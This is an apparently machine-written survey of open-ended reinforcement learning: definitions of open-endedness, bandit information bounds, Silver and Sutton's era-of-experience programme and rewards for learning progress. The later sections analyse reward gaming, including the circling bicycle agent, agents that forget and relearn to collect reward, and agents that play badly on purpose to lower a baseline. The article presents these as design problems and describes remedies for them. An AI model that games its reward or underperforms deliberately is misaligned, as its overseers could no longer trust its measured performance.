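# Open-ended reinforcement learning: training agents to keep improving across many tasks

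## From a fixed score to lifelong improvement

Open-ended reinforcement learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to build agents that keep improving across many tasks for as long as they run. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, making actions that lead to reward more likely and other actions less likely. Researchers mostly apply the method to one task at a time, such as playing a board game or making a robot walk, and stop training when the score stops rising. In open-ended learning, the score on any one task matters less than whether the agent keeps getting better at new tasks.

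### Learning a single game

An agent might play small games on a grid. In the first game, it starts in one corner of a maze and can move up, down, left or right. The maze and the rules for what happens when the agent walks into a wall make up the *environment*. The designer adds a reward to define what counts as playing well, such as one point for reaching the exit. The environment and reward together make a *task*, so giving a point for every coin instead would make a different task in the same maze. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts in the corner and ends when the agent reaches the exit or has made 200 moves.

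The agent picks its moves using a *policy*, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action. In all but the smallest games, the policy is a neural network. The network takes in the squares of the grid as numbers, combines them using many adjustable weights, and outputs four probabilities, one for each direction. Before training, each probability is near 25%, so the agent moves almost at random.

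Training needs a single number for how well an episode went. That number is the *return*, the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first move, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the exit on its tenth move gets a return of about 0.91. An agent that takes fifty moves gets about 0.61, and one that never arrives gets 0. The discount alone therefore gives shorter routes a higher return.

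One common family of training methods, policy gradients, works as follows. The agent plays an episode. The training program compares the return G with a baseline b, for instance the average return of recent episodes. Then, for every move a that the agent made in a situation s, it shifts the network's weights θ a little:

θ ← θ + α(G − b) ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

The term πθ(a | s) is the policy's probability of choosing that move, the gradient ∇θ points in the direction that raises this probability, and α is a small step size. After a better-than-average episode, all of its moves become slightly more likely, including the pointless ones. But pointless moves occur in both good and bad episodes, so over thousands of episodes their adjustments roughly cancel, while the adjustments for useful moves add up.

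When every episode brings the same return, G − b is zero and the weights don't change. This happens once the agent solves the maze by an equally short route every time, or when it never finds the exit.

### When the games keep coming

Now suppose a second maze has a locked door and a key, a third has crates to push, and the designers (or a program) keep adding games indefinitely. The agent's *lifetime* is everything it does across all these episodes and games, and it keeps what it has learned throughout. Its *competence* at a game is its chance of succeeding at that game.

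Such training has no final score to mark its end. What the agent learned earlier also begins to matter. An agent that can already find its way around walls does not need to learn this again for the crates. But the agent uses the same weights for every game, so adjusting them for the crates can ruin its play in the first maze. Researchers call this loss *forgetting*.

The system also needs a *task selector* to choose what the agent practises next. The selector may be a separate teacher or the agent itself, and the order and frequency of the tasks it chooses form the *curriculum*. Suppose the collection has grown to a hundred games. The agent almost always wins sixty, has never won thirty, and sometimes wins the other ten. If the selector picks games evenly, the agent spends nine episodes in ten on games where the return hardly varies and the update above is near zero. If it picks only the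 ten, the agent may get worse at the sixty without practice, and it won't find out whether any of the thirty have become winnable.

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, write the change of aim as a formula. They treat open-ended learning as reinforcement learning that maximises the gain in knowledge and skills instead of reward, and split a robot's life into two phases. In the first, the robot explores with no assigned task. In the second, an examiner draws goals g at random from a distribution τ(g) of everything a user might ask for in that environment, and measures the total reward R(g) that the robot's policy π earns on each. The best weights to come out of the first phase are then

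θ* = arg max E over g ∼ τ(g) of [ E over π of R(g) ]

where E stands for an average. Reward is still there, but it serves as an examination on goals that the robot did not know in advance. The formula fits the growing collection of games only in part, because it takes the pool of possible goals as given, and an average over today's hundred games leaves open how the agent will do on those that designers add next year. Baldassarre and colleagues raise a practical worry as well: a robot that follows only its own curiosity may learn a great deal that is of no use to its owner, or may search a personal bag or break fragile objects along the way.

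### Neighbouring fields

Several other research programmes also train one agent on many tasks, and their names overlap.

In *multi-task learning*, researchers train one policy on a fixed list of tasks, such as fifty games, and stop when the average score is good enough. *Curriculum learning* puts tasks in order, usually to prepare the agent for a target chosen in advance. For example, an agent might train in empty rooms, then corridors, then the hard maze it is meant to solve. Baldassarre and colleagues describe curriculum learning as more focused than open-ended learning for this reason, though they add that some researchers let the learner work out the sequence for itself. *Meta-learning* trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly. An agent trains on many mazes so that it can master an unfamiliar one in two or three episodes instead of thousands, which can be useful even if the set of mazes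 never grows.

*Continual learning* is harder to distinguish from open-ended learning. It usually involves a stream of data or tasks that changes over time and that the agent did not choose, as when the walls of the maze shift every week. In 2023, David Abel and colleagues formally defined a problem as continual if the best agents for it never settle on one policy. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) object in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* that an agent could meet this condition by switching forever among a few old policies. And if the walls only rotate through the same four layouts, an agent that does not forget will learn all four and have no reason to change again. They argue that an open-ended problem must keep producing things that some observer would consider new. They reserve the term *lifelong learning* for the separate ability to retain old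 skills while acquiring others.

Authors do not observe these distinctions consistently. Sigaud and colleagues found more than 200 machine-learning papers from 2022 that used the term "open-ended learning", but very few attempts to define it. Some authors attribute the open-endedness to an environment that never runs out of problems, and others to an agent that always has a reason to keep learning. Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, said "All learning is continual" in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and he finds it odd that the field needs the extra word.

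### Where the idea came from

The two ways of locating openness have separate histories. On the agent's side, in 1990 and 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning program for curiosity, first when its model of the world predicted badly and then, in a refined version, when its predictions were improving. Few people took this up at the time. Around 2000, Juyang Weng and colleagues sketched robots that would develop somewhat as children do, learning tasks unknown to the programmer, and the field of developmental robotics grew out of that work. By 2004, Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and others had brought psychology's idea of intrinsic motivation into reinforcement learning. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is enjoyable in itself.

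The question of open-endedness in environments came from artificial life, a field whose researchers simulate evolution in software. According to Sigaud and colleagues, most of these programs settled into a fixed state or a repeating cycle, and researchers began to ask what conditions let evolution keep producing new forms. In 2019, Rui Wang and colleagues extended this question to neural-network agents with POET, an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while training agents to cross them. In 2021 and 2023, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied deep reinforcement learning on a far larger scale, in a simulated world where the mix of training tasks changes as the agent improves.

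### Who pursues it in 2026, and why

The best-known recent case for the aim is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top Go players in 2016. He and Sutton argue that large language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which can reproduce many human abilities but is unlikely to take them far past those abilities. In mathematics, coding and science, the data good enough to improve a strong model is nearly used up, and it can't include proofs that people haven't found yet. A fixed recipe for making synthetic data won't help for long, because a stronger agent soon outgrows it. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn from their own interactions with their environment, since that data gets better as the agent does.

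Two parts of Silver and Sutton's proposal bear directly on lifelong improvement. The agent should have one long stream of experience, whereas most language models carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next. Its rewards should also be "grounded", meaning that they measure the results of its actions. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the recipe on paper is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton think that prejudgement limits the agent, since it cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the standard example, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, and raters would presumably have marked it down, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

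The illustration also shows a weakness, because "improve my fitness" has no clear point at which success can be judged exactly. A game of Go does, as does an attempt at a formal proof, where a checker accepts or rejects every line. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and that the user's satisfaction could correct it over time. They present this as a sketch, without experiments, and acknowledge that earlier agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems to open-ended ones.

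Both men now have companies. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants it to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence", according to an unnamed source cited by Kahn. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’*, 2026). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) calls this Europe's largest seed round to date. By September Silver had brought in six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. The company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on Google's cloud, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

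Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, when they left Keen Technologies, the AI firm of the games programmer John Carmack. Their starting point is what they call the big world hypothesis. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Cole, 2026) summarises it as the idea that the world is too large for any model to learn everything beforehand, so an agent has to keep learning while it works. Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each moment as it comes, without storing or replaying data. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs. Sutton considers today's deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". In his own design, which he presented in the 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture*, every component learns all the time and the agent sets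 itself subtasks from features it has discovered.

Plenty of researchers doubt that learning from experience can do without human data. Some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI believe that language models can still go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The doubt is reasonable, as a new grid game that gives its only point after one particular sequence of twenty moves would show. An untrained agent that picks among four directions at random will hit on the sequence about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. A model pretrained on human writing already has the information that keys open doors and that exits are worth finding, so it may need only a handful of tries. In Go, a program that plays against itself gets a signal from every game because every game has a winner, but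 most environments don't provide feedback so readily.

Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They write that agents trained on human data were competent at a far wider range of tasks than earlier agents trained in simulators, and they expect a small amount of human data to steer a large amount of autonomous learning. Kahn writes that purists such as Silver take a stricter view, that an AI will have to discard human knowledge and work from first principles. Silver and Sutton's main example favours the milder position. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from roughly a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated about a hundred million more through its own trial and error.

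## What an environment must offer for improvement to continue

A system like AlphaProof can keep learning mathematics because there is always another theorem to prove. An agent in a maze has nothing more to learn once it knows the shortest route to the exit. Most training environments fall between these two, and it isn't obvious from looking at one whether it could support improvement indefinitely or only for a very long time. Since 2023, several groups have written definitions that bear on this question, but the groups disagree about what has to keep growing.

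### Novelty to an observer

Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness for a process that produces a stream of *tokens*, which can be goals, environments, policies or nearly anything else. An observer considers the process open-ended if, at every moment, it will still produce at least one token that the observer will find new. The process must therefore produce infinitely many different tokens, so a program that draws goals from a finite list can't meet the definition.

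Sigaud and colleagues point out that even trivial goals can meet the definition of an open-ended problem. An agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 and so on faces one. So does a robot whose target speed keeps rising towards its top speed without reaching it, because each target differs slightly from all the earlier ones. Sigaud and colleagues suggest using an observer with a stricter standard for what counts as new, or a process that also invents new kinds of goal, though they admit that the new kinds could be trivial too.

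Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, replace the observer's verdict with a prediction error. A system produces *artifacts* X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, for example successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the first t of them and then predicts a later one, X_T, with error ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions, where E again stands for an average:

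Novelty: for all t < T there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that an observer who stops studying will keep meeting artifacts that are harder to predict. Learnability means that more study always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. (This is a different notion from the learnability score, a rule for choosing tasks that comes up later.)

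Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why both novelty and learnability matter. If the set shows only static, the observer soon learns how the dots are distributed. The exact picture stays unpredictable, but it isn't novel because it doesn't become more unpredictable over time. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated channels, each may be surprising, but the sequence isn't learnable because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next.

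Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who observes it and for how long. Someone who already knew perfect play in Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, while an average player would at some point stop being able to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues put human observers first because the aim is to make things that people value. The systems they examine produce less novelty over time. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in the simulated world XLand, began to show less novelty after about a month of training, and POET will level off once its agents can cross every terrain its settings allow. Hughes and colleagues call a system like AdA *finitely* open-ended. They argue that a language model that learns from a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for anyone who can model that dataset. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which adopts their definition,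 places language models with added memory between a static model and a fully open-ended agent.

### Novelty without improvement

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to both definitions because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. For example, an agent that always reaches the exit of its maze might take ever more elaborate detours, each building on the last. An observer could find the detours both novel and learnable, even though the agent would be no better at mazes than before. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work.

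Hughes and colleagues have a partial answer, because the observer can choose what to predict. An observer who predicts the agent's scores instead of its movements won't find detours novel. But the definition would still measure how hard the scores are to predict, not whether they go up. Hughes and colleagues also mention that other researchers beat reimplementations of AlphaZero with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn, so those systems evidently still had basic gaps after a long run of novel play.

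### The bit-equivalent

Zhu and Van Roy define open-endedness by the information an agent needs to do well. They study *bandits*, the simplest reinforcement-learning problems. At each step the agent picks an action (called an arm), gets a reward, and faces the same choice again. The reward for each action depends on a parameter θ that the agent doesn't know.

Their measure is the *mutual information* I(θ; A), the average amount a person would learn about θ from seeing only the agent's action A. If the agent picks at random, its action reveals nothing about θ and the mutual information is zero. Suppose there are 1,024 buttons, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1, and the agent presses the right one. Its action identifies one possibility out of 1,024, which would otherwise take ten yes-or-no questions, so the mutual information is 10 bits.

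The *bit-equivalent* of an expected reward ρ is the least information that is enough to earn it:

B_ρ = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A that bring an expected reward of at least ρ

With the buttons, an expected reward of 1/1,024 requires no information, since random pressing earns it. A reward of 1 requires 10 bits. For an expected reward of ½, the agent must press the right button half the time, which takes about 4 bits rather than 5 because the onlooker can't tell which presses are guesses.

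Zhu and Van Roy judge an agent by converting its expected reward at each step to a bit-equivalent and averaging the results over the first T steps. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. Reward alone would be a poor guide. If a button marked n always gives a reward of n, an agent that is told this can keep increasing its reward forever. But it needs no information about θ to do this, so its bit-equivalent stays at zero.

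### Environments that run out

With finitely many actions, improvement by this measure always ends. Identifying one of |A| actions takes at most log₂|A| bits, so no attainable reward can have a bit-equivalent above that. For 1,024 actions, the cap is 10 bits. The cap holds however much else the agent could learn. For example, if each arm gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1 with infinitely many decimal places, a single noiseless pull reveals an infinite amount of information, but the agent only needs to know which arm is best.

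Infinitely many actions aren't enough either. Suppose a bandit has infinitely many arms, and the average payout of each is an independent draw from the same distribution. After T pulls the agent has tried at most T arms, and the untried ones all look alike, so it can number the arms in the order in which it first tries them. It then chooses among at most T arms at each pull, so the average bit-equivalent can't exceed log T. That limit is about 10 bits after a thousand pulls and 20 after a million. Raising the limit by one bit takes twice as many pulls, because the agent can't use what it learns about one arm to predict the payout of another.

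An agent can run out of new things to learn even when the arms are related. In an ordinary linear bandit, each action combines up to d features, and the vector θ holds the value of each feature, so every pull gives information about many actions at once. But when the rewards are noisy, the agent keeps measuring the same d numbers more precisely, and the total information it gathers over T pulls grows no faster than d log T.

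### The insatiable linear bandit

Zhu and Van Roy make an environment open-ended by giving it infinitely many features. In their *insatiable linear bandit*, the agent acts by choosing any finite set of features. Each feature has a hidden value θᵢ, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The reward is the sum of the chosen features' values, plus noise.

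A feature is worth including if its value is above zero, which is one standard deviation above the mean. This is true of 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16% of features, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent that knows a feature's value will switch it on if the value is positive and leave it off otherwise, so a fully learned feature adds max(θᵢ, 0) to the reward. On average this is

E[max(θᵢ, 0)] = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

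where φ is the height of the bell curve. An agent that has learned 1,000 features will therefore switch on about 160, leave about 840 off, and earn about 83 per step. Switching on an untried feature costs 1 on average, so the agent has to pay for what it learns.

The agent can't earn much reward without learning. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). An expected reward of 83 from 1,000 features therefore has a bit-equivalent of at least about 240 bits. The bit-equivalent is at most about 630 bits, which is enough to record which of the features are on.

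Unlike the bandit with independent arms, this one lets the agent combine choices. A thousand independent arms give the agent a thousand actions and at most 10 bits, whereas a thousand features give it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ actions and up to 1,000 bits. Whatever the agent learns about one feature stays useful in every combination that includes it.

### How an agent can keep up

An open-ended environment helps only if the agent can exploit it. *Thompson sampling* is a standard method for bandit problems. The agent keeps a probability distribution over θ, the unknown parameters that determine the rewards, based on what it has seen so far. At each step it draws a θ from this distribution and takes the action that would be best if that θ were correct. This leads it to try actions that might be good and drop those that have turned out badly.

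This fails immediately in the insatiable bandit. At any point the agent has tried only finitely many features, and about 16% of the untried ones come out positive in its draw, so it would have to switch on infinitely many, which the rules don't allow. Restricting the agent to the first M features makes the action legal, but the agent then takes a loss that grows with M. If 10,000 of these features are untried, it switches on about 1,600 of them, each worth −1 on average, and loses about 1,600 in a single step. A small fixed M avoids this loss but leaves only 2ᴹ actions, so the bit-equivalent can't exceed M bits.

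Zhu and Van Roy's variant, truncated Thompson sampling, lets M grow. It divides the agent's lifetime into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. During an epoch of n steps, the agent runs ordinary Thompson sampling on only the first αn features, where α is a small constant. This gives it enough time to learn which of those features are worth having. In late epochs, its average reward is close to 0.083αn per step. Each epoch has twice as many steps and features as the one before, so average reward rises in proportion to time, and the bit-equivalent rises with it. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that no agent can achieve faster than linear growth in this environment.

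This shows that open-ended learning is possible in principle, but it is not yet a practical method. The proof requires α to be around 1/20,000 or smaller, so an epoch of a million steps would cover only about 50 features. The designers also supply the sequence of learning targets, here the first m features for a growing m. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that this may make such algorithms fragile in practice. In an unfamiliar environment, nobody would know the right sequence beforehand, and the task selector would have to find it.

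The definition so far covers only bandits. In a maze, a move changes the agent's position and so what it can do next, and information goes out of date when the walls shift. Zhu and Van Roy leave both complications to future work.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that an environment can be open-ended even when its rewards are bounded. They pass the sum of feature values through a logistic curve, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The bit-equivalent of ρ is then at least 2 log(1/(1 − ρ)) − 2 log 2, which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. But in the noiseless case they work out, their bound implies that a simple agent's expected reward passes 0.999 within 150 steps. The agent keeps improving indefinitely by this measure, but everything it learns after that adds less than 0.001 to its expected reward.

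### Agents that never settle

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) count a problem as continual reinforcement learning if all of the best agents keep learning forever. They define learning as switching between policies in response to experience. The policies come from a *basis*, a set of fixed policies such as all those that one neural network can express with different weights. An agent that settles on one of them for good has stopped learning.

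Abel and colleagues give an example with ten grid worlds that have different walls and rewards. At each step, the current world has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being replaced by another, and the agent isn't told which one it is in. No single policy in the basis is best in all ten. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. One version kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, and the other gradually reduced its adjustments to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that kept adjusting received more reward.

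Nothing grows in this example or in the maze that rotates through four layouts. Whether the agent has to keep relearning the ten worlds depends on the basis. If the basis includes policies with memory, one fixed policy might recognise each world and perform well in all ten, and the problem would no longer be continual. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the basis can do this to nearly any continual problem. They argue that the choice of basis still isn't arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit which networks people can build. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) call for a more thorough break with convention, arguing that the field's focus on optimal policies and its episodic benchmarks work against continual learning.

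### The big world hypothesis

Whether an agent needs to keep learning indefinitely may depend on how large it is compared with its problem. Under the big world hypothesis, the starting point of Javed and Sutton's Oak Lab, agents will often remain too small. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the announcement of an early talk on the idea, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent in many problems, so the agent can't represent the best policy. Such an agent does better to keep adjusting an approximate policy to its current surroundings than to look for a final one.

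Computers keep getting more powerful, but *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two reasons why the world may remain too complex for them to simulate fully. More computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, and it fills the world with more complex agents, which a full simulation would have to include. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues on logical grounds that, because an agent is part of its world, a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent.

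Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Earlier work created big worlds by restricting the agent, for instance by limiting its memory. Lewandowski and colleagues consider such limits ad hoc and point out that they prevent researchers from improving agents by making them larger. They instead put the agent inside the environment, as a program that the environment runs. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that all follow one simple rule and together can carry out any computation. An agent there would be a finite patch of cells, so it would always be smaller than the grid around it.

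Lewandowski and colleagues also give the agent a goal, which they call *interactivity*. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so with the agent's past behaviour as input. Interactivity is high when the future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. Nobody can compute shortest programs in general, so in practice they compare the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If the predictor stops learning, the two are identical and interactivity is zero. They prove that an agent's capacity always limits how well it can pursue this goal, and that the agent always does worse if it stops learning.

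In the experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues, the agent observes only its own actions. A deep network with ReLUs, the usual non-linear units, failed to sustain interactivity. A deep linear network did sustain it, and reached much higher levels with more layers. The linear network learned to produce a continually shifting wave. This is learning without end, but it is no closer to useful competence than the detours in the maze. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity can learn other behaviour of the same complexity, including behaviour that earns reward, but their experiment doesn't test this.

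### A fixed collection of games

Suppose the designers of the grid games stop after making a hundred. If the games are the tokens, the collection doesn't meet Sigaud and colleagues' definition because it is finite. An unlimited supply of goals within the games would meet it, though those goals might be as trivial as counting. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, the collection is finitely open-ended at best, because a person watching the agent will eventually stop seeing new abilities.

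The bit-equivalent gives a rough estimate of where improvement must end. Suppose each game always starts the same way, has no chance events, and allows at most 200 moves in four directions. Each move takes 2 bits to record, so a full solution takes at most 400 bits for one game and 40,000 for all hundred. If each complete set of solutions counts as a single action, the collection is a bandit with finitely many actions and a cap of 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. The cap is much higher if the games generate a new layout for every episode, because the agent must then handle layouts it has never seen. There is still a cap, though, because a network with a fixed number of weights can represent only finitely many policies on a digital computer.

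According to Abel and colleagues, an agent playing the hundred games needs to keep learning forever only if it is too small to hold a good policy for each game, or can't tell which game it is playing. Lewandowski and colleagues similarly note that a large enough agent can exceed the bounded capacity of a typical environment.

AdA's levelling-off suggests that both the environment and the agent can limit improvement. Hughes and colleagues attribute it to the limited richness of XLand's tasks and the size of AdA's network. They report that when AdA's developers added tasks or enlarged the network, the resulting agents could handle a wider range of environments.

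## Rewarding improvement instead of performance

Endless room for improvement in an environment doesn't help if the agent can earn just as much without improving. In the grid games, reaching the exit earns one point whether the agent does it for the first time or the thousandth, so it can keep collecting points in a maze it has already mastered. One alternative is to reward learning progress, the change in competence over a period of training. An agent that raised its win rate in a maze from 20% to 60% would then earn 0.4, while one that already won every time would earn nothing.

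### What the changes add up to

Suppose training consists of n stretches of a thousand episodes each. Let C₀ be the agent's competence at the start and Cₜ its competence after stretch t. If each stretch earns the change Cₜ₊₁ − Cₜ and later rewards count in full, the lifetime total is

(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) = Cₙ − C₀

Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The sum is final competence minus initial competence, and the agent can no longer change the initial value. Maximising total improvement over a fixed lifetime is therefore equivalent to maximising final competence. An agent that learns everything near the end of its lifetime gets as much total reward as one that learns the same things near the beginning.

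With a discount factor γ below 1, timing matters. For a lifetime without end, the total becomes

Σ γᵗ(Cₜ₊₁ − Cₜ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗCₜ₊₁ − C₀

where both sums run over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. C₁ enters the first reward with weight 1 and the second with weight −γ, which leaves 1 − γ. C₂ keeps γ − γ², or γ(1 − γ), and the later values follow the same pattern. These weights add up to 1, so the first term on the right is an average of the agent's competence over its lifetime, with early stretches counting most. With γ = 0.9, an agent that jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first stretch and stays there earns 0.4. If it makes the same jump in the tenth stretch, it earns about 0.15.

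Apart from the constant C₀, the right-hand side is just a reward for being competent. If the designer counts every change in competence, up and down, over the whole lifetime, rewarding improvement favours the same behaviour as rewarding performance. The total for any one game also can't exceed 1, so the overall total can grow without limit only if new games keep arriving.

### Improvement as reward shaping

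This result is closely related to an older one about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal that it would rarely find alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

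F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, these additions cancel as the changes in competence do, leaving only −Φ of the starting situation. This shifts every policy's return from that start by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

Other extra rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. With a potential that rises towards the goal, the agent would have lost as much reward driving away as it gained driving back.

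Competence can serve as the potential if the agent's own weights count as part of the situation. The reward for improvement then splits into two parts:

Cₜ₊₁ − Cₜ = (γCₜ₊₁ − Cₜ) + (1 − γ)Cₜ₊₁

The part in brackets is a shaping reward, so it can't change which behaviour is best. The remainder is an ordinary reward for competence. When γ = 1 the remainder vanishes, but the theorem then also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the lifetime. Here it ends at Cₙ, the agent's final competence, which is therefore still rewarded.

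Shaping can still affect how fast an agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that has the potential added to its initial estimates of future reward. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit depends on those initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. If a bonus for improvement has the potential-based form, adding it to the task's reward therefore gives the agent at most a head start.

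### Forgetting in order to relearn

Designers may be tempted to drop the negative rewards, since punishing an agent for a bad stretch seems to discourage it from trying anything new. Suppose that competence at one game goes from 0.2 to 0.6, falls to 0.3 while the agent practises something else, and returns to 0.6. Four ways of counting give these rewards:

| What counts | First stretch | Second stretch | Third stretch | Total |
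|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed changes | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Gains alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Absolute changes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Gains over the previous best | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

An agent that reached 0.6 and stayed there would get 0.4 under all four. Counting only gains therefore gives an extra 0.3 for forgetting and relearning, and ten more rounds would add another 3.0. Counting absolute changes gives twice as much for each round. The bicycle agent rode in circles for the same reason, except that its reward tracked distance instead of competence. Signed changes give no such bonus, and with discounting the detour lowers the total. At γ = 0.9, it is 0.4 − 0.27 + 0.243 = 0.373.

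The agent doesn't need to plan this cycle. Training strengthens whatever behaviour comes before reward, so the cycle can develop if the agent's actions affect what it forgets and if rewards in later episodes count towards earlier actions.

A task selector can fall into the same cycle. Suppose practice with the crates raises the agent's competence there from 0.3 to 0.6 but lowers it in the maze from 0.6 to 0.3, and practice in the maze does the reverse. If the selector is rewarded for the gain on the game it just chose, it can alternate between the two and receive 0.3 every time, while the agent's combined competence stays at 0.9. If it were rewarded for the sum of the signed changes on both games, its reward would be zero. Absolute changes can still be useful for choosing tasks, since a fall in competence shows that the agent needs to practice that game.

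### Baselines that the agent can lower

Rewarding only gains over the previous best removes the cycle, but the agent then loses no reward if it forgets a game for good. Measurement noise can also earn it rewards when it hasn't improved. If an agent's true competence stays at 0.5 and each test has ten episodes, it will win nine or more about once in 93 tests. After a few hundred tests, its record will probably be 0.9 or higher, and it will have been rewarded each time the record rose.

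Rewarding either signed changes or gains over the previous best also lets an agent earn more by doing badly in the first test. An agent that could win 20% of its attempts but loses them all starts from 0 instead of 0.2, so if it later reaches 0.6, it earns 0.6 rather than 0.4. An agent can exploit any baseline it can influence in this way, including an average of its recent results, if it gains more later than it loses by playing badly now.

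The designer can prevent this by measuring the baseline before the reward for improvement applies, or by taking it from a frozen copy of the agent or from a different agent. A fixed baseline also solves a problem with new games, where rewarding improvement over an agent's own initial competence favours agents that generalise worse. An agent with general skills may win 80% of its first attempts at an unfamiliar maze, which leaves only 20 percentage points to gain, while an agent without such skills starts near zero and can gain almost 100. Comparing both with an untrained agent avoids this, but the reward is then again performance minus a constant.

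### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, dealt with forgetting by building the check into the learning process itself. His framework has no running reward for progress. It searches for pairs consisting of a new task and a modified version of the agent, which he calls the solver, and accepts a pair only if it passes three tests:

1. The old solver can't solve the new task.
2. The modified solver can.
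3. The modified solver can still solve every task accepted so far.

The search adds the first pair that passes to the record and starts again from the modified solver, so the number of solved tasks can only rise. Forgetting a skill and relearning it doesn't help, because the third test rejects any change that loses a skill. Playing badly on purpose doesn't help either, if the first test really demonstrates that the old solver fails.

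The search favours pairs that are quick to find and check, so it begins with very easy tasks, such as copying an input to the output. Once the solver can copy inputs in general, further copying tasks fail the first test. A task may also be to solve an old problem with less time or memory. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum saving, since the system could otherwise make tiny improvements endlessly.

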